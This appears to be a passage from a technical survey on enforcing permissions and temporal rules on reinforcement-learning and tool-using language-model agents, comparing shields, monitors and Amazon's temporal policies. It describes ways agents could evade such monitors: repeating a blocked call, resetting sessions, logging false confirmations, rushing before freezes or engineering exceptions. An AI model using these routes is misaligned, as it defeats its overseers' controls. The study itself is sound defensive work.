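| 3 | 3 | Open, bell rings | Every move is allowed, because the zone is still open at step 4 |
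| 4 | 4 | Open | No move is allowed, because cells 3, 4 and 5 are all closed at step 5 |
| 5 | 5 | Closed | The robot has broken the rule |

Turning back at the bell wouldn't have helped, because cell 3 is three steps from either end. The robot's mistake was entering cell 3.

Building a proper shield means working backwards from the violation. One step before the zone closes, the robot is safe only outside the zone or in cells 1 and 5. Two steps before, it is also safe in cells 2 and 4. Since the bell can ring at any time, the shield has to keep the robot out of cell 3 even while the zone is open, which ensures that the robot never breaks the rule but also prevents it from ever reaching B.

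Better information about the zone solves this. With three steps' warning, cell 3 is safe and the robot can cross. It can also cross if the bell never rings within three steps of a reopening, provided the robot leaves A as soon as the zone reopens. The monitor's state must then include the time since the reopening.

Neufeld's earlier normative supervisor removes prohibited actions one state at a time. If no permitted action is left, it recommends the one that breaks the norms least. This is a reasonable fallback for a robot already trapped in the zone, but it doesn't keep the robot from getting trapped. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) reports that an agent in Neufeld's later work committed avoidable violations in deadlocks of this kind.

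### Shields for rules that change

The shield for the corridor is computed for one fixed rule. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that can see obstacles only within a small square around itself, so the set of places it must avoid changes as it moves.

Before the robot starts, a program divides the square into cells and computes a separate shield for avoiding each one. The coarsest grid in the experiment has 400 cells, so preparing a shield for every combination of obstacles would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ problems. At each step of the run, the program combines the prepared shields instead:

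1. It selects the shields for the cells that now contain obstacles.
2. It keeps only the actions that all of these shields allow.
3. It removes any action that could lead to a state with no allowed actions, and repeats this until there are none left to remove.

The third operation is necessary because two shields can each leave the robot only a way out that the other blocks. Suppose a room has two exits, and one rule forbids the left exit while the other forbids the right. Each shield alone would let the robot enter the room, but under both rules it could never leave. Corsi and colleagues prove that the combined shield blocks no more actions than one computed from scratch on the same grid. The combined shield is also quicker to compute because the program can ignore actions that the prepared shields already exclude.

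Preparation took about 3, 7 and 19 minutes on three increasingly fine grids. The researchers then tested the method on 70 random navigation tasks. Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. Recomputing it from scratch took up to five times as long, with the widest gap on the finest grid. The simulated robot chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, so a real robot at that speed would often have to wait for its shield. The shields prevented every collision, but the robot sometimes got stuck.

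Switching shields is also risky, because the new shield may have no safe action for the robot's current position. Corsi and colleagues handle this by treating everything beyond the robot's view as an obstacle and keeping the old shield until the new one covers the robot's position. This works only because the obstacles never move, so a route that was safe under the old shield stays safe. If a zone closes around the robot, the old shield may allow a route that is no longer permitted. The method therefore suits restrictions that were always in place but that the agent has only just discovered. A freeze or revocation changes the rule itself, so the model has to include it from the start, like the bell in the corridor.

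Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start with a cautious shield and relax it as the agent learns about its surroundings. In their main example, a train may travel only as far as a point *e* that the network's scheduler has assigned. If the train is at position *x*, moving at speed *v*, and can brake at a rate of at least *b*, it can stop in time as long as

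*x* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *e*

At 20 metres per second and a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 metres per second squared, the train needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements during the journey show that the brakes achieve at least 0.8, the train needs only 250 metres, and the shield can let it brake later. The measurements are noisy, so the safety guarantee is probabilistic.

Feng and colleagues require that new knowledge never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. This is reasonable for facts about brakes, which were true before anyone measured them, but revoking a permission can make a safe state unsafe. Suppose the train is 250 metres from *e* and the scheduler moves *e* 100 metres closer. No shield can then guarantee that the train will stop in time. Restoring a permission doesn't cause this problem, because it only adds to what the agent may do.

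### Policies that take the formula as input

A shield changes which actions take effect, but the underlying policy may still choose actions suited to the old task. Researchers have therefore trained policies on many formulas so that a policy can follow a new one without further training. LTL2Action, an early system, gave the policy the formula's structure and updated the formula by progression after each step. The policy had to learn what the temporal operators meant during training. *DeepLTL* (2024) instead used paths through the formula's automaton, which show what has to happen next.

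*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, a system that gives the policy only its next subgoal. Each subgoal consists of something to reach and a set of things to avoid on the way. Training treats avoiding them as a hard constraint rather than as a penalty weighed against the reward.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) presents StructLTL, which gives the policy the whole sequence of subgoals. A program finds the paths through the automaton that would satisfy the formula and describes each step by what the agent must make true and what it must avoid. It then picks the path on which the policy seems most likely to succeed, and picks again whenever the automaton's state changes.

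Jackermeier and colleagues compared the systems in a simulated room with coloured zones, in which all the green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. Three of the eight tasks required the robot to account for this.

| System | Success on the three tasks that needed foresight | Success on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 28–35% | 18–91% |
| DeepLTL | 78–89% | 85–96% |
| GenZ-LTL | 49–65% | 92–100% |
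| StructLTL | 92–94% | 93–99% |

Pursuing one subgoal at a time therefore works well unless reaching one subgoal makes a later one impossible. A maintenance agent could face the same problem if it used its only approval on a minor repair and then needed one for a major repair.

GenZ-LTL's hard constraint seems to help it obey prohibitions. Guo and colleagues tested policies on endless tasks, in episodes ten times as long as those used in training. In the rooms with coloured zones, GenZ-LTL broke the prohibition in 3 to 7 percent of episodes, compared with 13 to 39 percent for DeepLTL.

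These policies can follow new formulas, but only if those formulas use propositions from training. In the tests, the policies received each formula at the start of an episode. If a company changed the formula halfway through an assignment, the new automaton would need the log from before the change, as a new monitor does.

Waiting may also be a problem, because the automaton represents "the zone reopens" like any other subgoal, although the robot can't make it happen. GenZ-LTL abandons a subgoal that takes much longer than any did in training, then tries another or reports failure. This makes sense for a destination the robot can't reach, but an agent waiting for a manager to end a long freeze could give up for the same reason.

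### Rushing, waiting and causing exceptions

A policy that observes the monitor's state can also learn what changes that state. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ*ᵗ*, where γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.95 and the zone closes for 20 steps, a delivery after the closure is worth 36 percent of the same delivery now. The learner therefore has an incentive to avoid the delay.

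One way is to rush changes through before a freeze. If the maintenance agent learns on day 3 that a freeze begins on day 4, it gains by making as many changes as it can on day 3, perhaps with less testing. Every write is permitted, so a monitor would not flag it and a shield would not block it. Starting freezes without notice would prevent the rush, but it would also interrupt agents in the middle of a job, like the robot in cell 3. A daily limit on writes would curb the rush while still giving agents notice.

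Managers usually want an agent to wait for a prohibition to lapse, but waiting becomes a problem when the delay itself creates an exception. In one of Alcaraz's examples, an automated tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It earns more by carrying more passengers, so it waits at a stop until it is late and then speeds to make up the time.

An agent can also bring about an exception more directly. Alcaraz takes an example from *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), in which Pac-Man must not eat ghosts but may eat an orange ghost next to him in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so Pac-Man has an incentive to seek out orange ghosts.

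Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance". The definition applies when an exception has switched off a norm and the agent then does what the norm would have forbidden. Two circumstances can excuse it:

- Something outside the agent's control caused the exception, and the agent had no fully compliant way to reach its goal.
- The exception arose while the agent was lawfully pursuing one of its goals, and no lawful route to that goal would have avoided the exception.

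As worded, the definition requires both excuses, but in the thesis's examples either one is enough. A car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road counts as behaving correctly, even though only the first excuse applies.

The proposed remedies rank the agent's objectives. Lex first minimises violations, then forbidden acts under exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and then considers reward. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. Lex-C adds two objectives before reward: reaching the goals, and complying with norms even when an exception applies. Lex-O is like Lex-C but accepts an exception that the agent caused while lawfully pursuing another goal.

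Alcaraz tested the remedies on six small examples. A policy that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of them, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. Lex-C and Lex-O differ only in an example that depends on a moral judgement. In it, an energy system shares power with its neighbours, which leaves it short, and the shortage entitles it to buy cheap energy for later. Alcaraz considers this legitimate, but recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees. The examples have only a few states each and come from the same conditions as the definition. They therefore show that the rankings implement the definition, but not whether the rankings would work in a large environment.

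None of the remedies prevents rushing, because an agent that acts before a prohibition starts doesn't need an exception. Alcaraz also leaves open what to do about agents that cooperate by switching off each other's restrictions. If a company allows emergency writes during a freeze, it would be safer to have a person declare the emergency and to check whether the agent caused it.

### What the methods must know in advance

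| Method | What it must know | What happens when the rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Normative restraining bolts | Which violations to penalise | The agent needs more training |
| Dynamic shields | How the robot moves, limits on disturbances, and every basic rule that might apply | A program combines the prepared shields |
| Adaptive shields | The form of the equations of motion and the size of the measurement noise; an expert must also prove the shield safe | The shield can only become less strict |
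| GenZ-LTL and StructLTL | How to label each state with the propositions true in it | The policy can follow a new formula about the same propositions |
| Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O | When each norm has an exception; Lex-C and Lex-O also need to know the goals | Alcaraz tested only fixed norms |

All of these experiments are much shorter than a 90-day assignment. StructLTL's endless tasks ran for 1,000 steps, which would take an agent about 17 minutes at one step a second. Small violation rates also add up, as labelling errors do. A policy with a 3 percent violation rate per episode has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 independent episodes without a violation. A learned policy would still need a separate check each time it acts.

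A shield for the maintenance agent would also need a model of its work. Permissions are easy to model because the monitor can track grants and freezes exactly. It is harder to predict how long a database change will take or when a manager will call a freeze. But the company may not need to predict freezes if it can promise some notice. If every freeze comes with an hour's warning and the agent never starts a batch that could take longer than an hour, it can always finish before the freeze begins.

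## Language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, short pieces of structured text that name a function and its arguments. The software around the model reads each call and runs the function, so a monitor between the model and the software can check each call before the function runs. If a rule concerns only the order of calls, the monitor, unlike a shield, doesn't need a model of the agent's surroundings.

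Several systems now enforce temporal rules at this point, and they stop the violations they target. But most of the rules in their tests set the order of steps, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. Very few describe a permission that lapses and later returns.

AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduced in 2025, is an early rule language for tool-using agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to issue a refund and the amount is above a limit, AgentSpec blocks the call. Later systems let rules depend on more of the agent's history, and some use AgentSpec as a baseline.

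### Agent-C: checking a call as the model writes it

Agent-C's rules come in five forms. "Forall" and "exists" concern single calls, while "before", "after" and "seq" relate two calls. Kamath and colleagues define each form by translating it into first-order logic. A "before" rule means that if the agent calls tool *P* under condition φ₁, it must already have called tool *Q* under condition φ₂:

∀*t* ((tool(*t*) = *P* ∧ φ₁) → ∃*u* (*u* < *t* ∧ tool(*u*) = *Q* ∧ φ₂))

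In the shop's rule, *P* opens an order and *Q* looks up a customer by email. The condition φ₂ requires that the lookup succeeded and that this customer owns the order.

Agent-C also writes the trace as a formula that fixes what happened at each step so far. It then uses Z3, an automatic solver, to check whether the trace and the rules can be true together. They can if the agent looks up the right customer before opening an order, but not if its first call opens the order, because the rule requires an earlier step. The check therefore determines whether some continuation of the trace satisfies the rules. If none does, the result corresponds to the verdict "violated".

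The check takes place while the model is still writing:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, the program deletes that argument and the model writes it again.
3. Once the call is complete, the program looks up any current facts the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
4. The program adds the call to the trace and runs the solver.
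5. If the solver finds no conflict, the call runs. Otherwise the program deletes everything back to the tool's name, and the model tries again.

After a set number of failures, the program records an error message for the model to read at its next step.

Backtracking, which deletes part of the output, requires the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word fragment. Companies that sell access to their models don't usually provide all of these probabilities, so for such models Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the prompt again. Both versions block every violation, but with the small model Qwen3-8B, backtracking raised the share of completed retail tasks from 36.5 to 42.1 percent and used 40 percent less input text on airline tasks.

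The main tests used simulated customers, with 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the table, "compliant" is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and "completed" is the share in which it also did what the customer needed. DynaGuard is a language model that checks each tool call against the policy, which is written in English.

| Model | Enforcement | Retail: compliant | Retail: completed | Airline: compliant | Airline: completed |
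|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
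| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

Every model in the table completed more tasks under Agent-C than without enforcement, whereas DynaGuard lowered Qwen3-32B's completion rate, especially in the shop. Some of Agent-C's improvement comes from the scoring, which gave an agent no credit for completion if it solved the customer's problem but broke a rule. This lowered the scores of the agents without enforcement. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so AgentSpec's scores depend partly on how well they used a competing system's language. The two commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules without enforcement.

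In another 17 tasks per domain, the customer tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 29 percent of the retail cases. With Agent-C, no agent complied, but this result adds no information beyond the compliance score, because the study counted harm only when an agent broke a rule.

Once a "before" rule in Agent-C is satisfied, it stays satisfied. The shop's agent must record the customer's confirmation before it cancels an order. If the customer confirms and then writes "wait, keep it", the rule still allows the cancellation because the confirmation is still in the trace. Agent-C has no equivalent of *since*, which would let the rule require that the customer has not withdrawn the confirmation after giving it.

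Agent-C's checks on current facts are more flexible. The agent may cancel an order only while the order's status is "pending", so this permission ends when the status changes. A company could handle grants in the same way by having the approval system keep the history and report whether a grant is live. But Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. A manager who revokes a grant changes that data, and the revocation could arrive between the lookup and the write.

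### AgentLTL: scoring, blocking and training

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use a single set of rules to score finished runs, to block calls and to train a model. The rules are in a first-order version of LTL on finite traces. Each has a weight, and a run's score is

1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

In one task the weights add up to 46.5, so breaking only a call-order rule of weight 4 would give a score of 1 − 4/46.5, or about 0.91.

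During a run, the program blocks a call only if the call would make some rule certain to fail. It waits until the end of the run to score rules about what must eventually happen.

The test had 12 artificial procedures, which required between 2 and 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. A program computed the correct sequence of calls for each task and derived the rules from it, so the score measures how closely a model followed a prescribed procedure. Seven models ran under three settings. In the first, nothing blocked their calls. In the second, the program blocked any call that broke a rule and sent a warning. In the third, it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

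| Model | No blocking | Block and warn | End after three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings raised the scores of five of the seven models. Ending the run left three models with lower scores than no blocking, since a stopped model can't correct its mistake or finish the remaining steps.

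The "block and warn" setting would be unsuitable for permissions because a model can override it. If the model's next call is identical to the blocked one, the program treats the repetition as deliberate and runs the call. Models rarely did this in these tests, but a maintenance agent could write during a freeze by making the same call twice in a row.

For the training experiment, Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 simpler tasks. On two procedures left out of training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points, from 3 to 18 of 39 tasks, and the compliance score rose from 0.628 to 0.803. Accuracy rose by the same amount on familiar procedures with unfamiliar tool names, so the model hadn't just memorised names. The improvement can't be credited to the rules alone, because the compliance score made up only half of the reward. The other half came from correct answers and similarity to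 the ideal sequence of calls, and the experiment didn't separate their effects.

None of the tested rules expires or comes back into force during a run. Each set is fixed before the run, and the six types of rule in the benchmark don't cover timing. The rule language could express a revocation, but not with its built-in test for a call, because that test is true if the call occurs anywhere in the trace. A rule built only from such tests would give the same verdict on grant, write, revoke (*g*, *w*, *r*) and on grant, revoke, write (*g*, *r*, *w*), although only the second contains an unlawful write. The rule's writer would have to add a custom test for what happens at the current step.

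### Soteria: a plan to return to after a block

A blocked agent may be unable to choose a next step, or may already have taken steps that leave it no permitted way to finish. Soteria, the system by He and colleagues, tries to prevent this by checking a plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan is like a flowchart, with tool calls as steps and conditions that select branches. The program verifier Dafny checks that every call will have valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy.

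In one example, the agent plans to look up a reservation, check that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. The airline also requires a check that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. The verifier finds a path that reaches the cancellation without this check, so the model has to repair the plan. If the model can't produce a fully verified plan in a limited number of attempts, the agent proceeds with the best partial one. In either case, a monitor checks each call during the run and blocks violations.

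The plan also helps the agent recover from a block. As results arrive, the program removes the branches that no longer apply and shows the agent what remains. If the booking is 26 hours old, for example, the program removes the branch with the cancellation and leaves the one in which the agent refuses the request.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. No run with Soteria broke a written rule, while the other methods reached at most 93 percent compliance. On average, Soteria completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternative, with gains ranging from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points depending on the model and benchmark.

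The 24-hour limit makes the permission expire, and nothing restores it for the same booking. The example plan takes the current time as an input and uses it to calculate the booking's age. If the booking is 23 hours old at the start and the customer takes two hours to reply, the calculation still gives 23 hours. This makes no difference in a short simulated conversation, but an agent that works for weeks would have to read the clock again just before cancelling.

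### Contracts, manuals and predictions

Xiao and colleagues use contracts that separate a rule's assumptions from its guarantees. This is useful for permissions because many guarantees depend on someone else. For example, an agent may be able to guarantee that it finishes every batch before a freeze only if managers give an hour's notice. A contract records that condition next to the guarantee, so if a manager gives no notice, the company can tell that the assumption failed rather than the agent.

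MENTOR, by Anand and colleagues, takes its rules from company manuals. One rule requires the agent to check the distance before making a booking. Like Agent-C's "before" rules, it sets the order of the two steps, and the check never expires.

ProbGuard estimates the chance that the current run will end in a violation, based on how often one kind of situation led to another in recorded runs. Suppose 40 percent of past runs in the agent's present situation went on to prepare a large write, and half of those then wrote without permission. The estimated risk is 20 percent, and ProbGuard intervenes if this exceeds a threshold. TRAC instead samples possible next steps from the model itself. Past runs are a good basis for predicting common mistakes, but a company whose recorded runs contain no freezes can't use them to estimate what its agent will do during a freeze.

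### Amazon's temporal policies

In August 2026, Amazon added temporal policies to Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Introducing the policies for Amazon, Eichenberger lists uses such as enforcing the order of steps, capping financial exposure and requiring human approval for high-value actions. A gateway between the agent and its tools applies the policies, allowing or denying each call.

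The policies are written in Dogwood, an open-source extension of Amazon's policy language Cedar. A Cedar policy applies to one request at a time, while a Dogwood policy can also refer to earlier calls and their results. Dogwood's core is a subset of metric first-order temporal logic, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). AWS's *Temporal policies* describes operators including a time-limited *since*, a test for whether something happened within a period, and counts and sums over a period.

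Dogwood can therefore express a permission that begins, lapses and returns. One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* allows a transfer only if a balance check has finished in the last five minutes and no request for the transaction history has finished since. The balance check acts as the grant, *g*, and the history request as the revocation, *r*, so the condition has the form ¬*r* since[0,5 min] *g*.

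| What happens in the session | May the agent make a transfer? |
|---|---|
| No balance check yet | No |
| A balance check | Yes |
| A history request after that check | No |
| A new balance check | Yes |

The table describes how the policy is meant to work, and Amazon's documentation gives no measurements of how well it controls real agents.

The maintenance agent's rule can't be expressed, because no condition can cover more than the last 24 hours. A manager could renew the seven-day grant every day, but the 24-hour limit is more dangerous for freezes. Suppose a policy forbids writes if a freeze has started in the last 24 hours and none has ended since. The freeze that begins on day 4 continues until day 6, but after 24 hours its start is too old to count. The policy then stops forbidding writes, so an agent with a fresh grant could write during the freeze.

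Separate session histories are another obstacle to recording freezes and revocations as events. The policy uses only the calls in the agent's own session, and gateways that identify their callers keep separate histories for two callers who use the same session name, as AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains. So if a manager revokes a grant under their own login, the revocation won't appear in the agent's history.

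A company can avoid both problems by giving the agent a tool that looks up the current status of the grant and the freeze. The policy then allows a write only if a lookup in the last five minutes found an active grant and no freeze. If the agent stops looking, its permission ends. A freeze that begins just after a lookup could still go unnoticed for up to five minutes.

The history is also lost when a session ends, and the next session starts with an empty one. A session ends after 24 hours without activity, or when someone adds or changes a temporal policy that governs it. An empty history is safe for permissions, because the agent has to obtain its grants again, but unsafe for prohibitions that depend on past events. In one of AWS's examples, an agent that has read patient records may not send anything to outside systems for the rest of the session. If the company then edits a temporal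 policy that governs the session, the agent has to start a new one, where the ban no longer applies even though the records may still be in the model's context.

The application chooses the session name, so it can reset a limit by choosing a new name. AWS warns that such a limit isn't a security control against a determined caller.

Overlapping calls cause a different problem. In an example reported by InfoQ, an agent with a $5,000 limit requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished, while one that adds up requested transfers denies the third. Another of Amazon's examples has a similar problem. An approval is good for a single transfer, but the policy checks that no transfer has finished since the approval, so two simultaneous requests could both use it. Commit-time authorization avoids this by having the database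 use up the approval as part of the write.

Temporal policies also lack some of Cedar's advantages. Automated tools can analyse a set of Cedar policies in advance, but not a set that contains temporal conditions. Rules about what must eventually happen are planned but not yet available. Each policy can contain at most three temporal operators, and each collection of policies can contain at most 25 temporal policies. With one rule per policy, a collection could hold Soteria's 24 airline rules but not its 33 shop rules.

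### What "100 percent conformance" means

Agent-C and Soteria both report 100 percent conformance, meaning that no call that went through the monitor broke a written rule, given the facts the monitor had. Since the monitor blocks every call that would break a rule, the score mainly confirms that the software works as designed and isn't evidence that the model has become more careful.

The first condition is that calls go through the monitor. Writes that bypass it don't affect the score. Amazon's policies are similarly limited, since they don't control requests between a gateway and an agent's runtime when the two are in different accounts or regions.

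The monitor's facts can also be wrong. In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, the agent records the customer's confirmation in the trace by calling a tool named "action_confirmed". It could record a confirmation that the customer never gave, and the cancellation would count as compliant. The method of He and colleagues guards against some bad data by stopping the run if a tool's result doesn't match its description, for example if a payment returns no confirmation number. This wouldn't catch a false result that has the right form.

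An agent can also score perfectly while getting little done. An agent that never calls a tool breaks no "before" rule, and Qwen3-32B under Agent-C left nearly half of the retail tasks and almost two-thirds of the airline tasks unfinished. Agent-C also can't guarantee that an agent fulfills its duties. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, the monitor has nothing to block before the run ends. If a file is still open then, Agent-C ends the run with an error, and its proof of compliance covers only runs that end normally.

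AgentLTL's scores can't be compared with Agent-C's percentages. A score of 0.96 means that the run satisfied 96 percent of the rules by weight, including rules about completing the procedure, not that 96 percent of runs were free of violations.

### How long the tests last

AgentLTL's longest procedures had 50 calls. The ordinary tasks in the Agent-C study took Qwen3-32B about eight minutes on average, and a 90-day assignment is about 16,000 times as long. The table shows how much evidence there is about permissions that change over such a period.

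| System | When it checks | Tested on | Do permissions lapse and return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | While the model writes a call | 165 ordinary and 34 hostile customer-service tasks | Some lapse when an order's status changes; its examples include no restoration |
| AgentLTL | Before each call and after the run | 12 artificial procedures | No |
| Soteria | Before the run and before each call | 207 tasks from three benchmarks | The example right to cancel expires after 24 hours and doesn't return |
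| Amazon's temporal policies | Before each call | Documented examples only | Yes, within 24 hours |

An exact check that blocks an unauthorised write at the tenth call will also block it at the millionth, provided its record is intact, but it may become slower. Agent-C gives the solver the whole trace, although it reuses earlier work, and limits each check to two minutes. It runs a call only if the solver finds no conflict, so a check that ran out of time would block even a lawful call. A monitor built for the maintenance agent's rule would need only the date of a grant and whether a freeze is on, so it wouldn't slow down as the trace grew.

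The larger gap in the evidence concerns events that short tasks leave out. Over 90 days, grants expire, managers change their minds, the monitor restarts, and the company edits its rules while some permissions are suspended. Researchers could test these cases in much less time with a simulated clock. An agent could work through the maintenance example's first two weeks in a few minutes, and the test could restart the monitor during the freeze or delay the message that revokes the second grant. Researchers would know whether each write should be allowed. Such a test would show whether the enforcement system keeps the right permissions in force, but not how a model behaves after reading weeks of messages.
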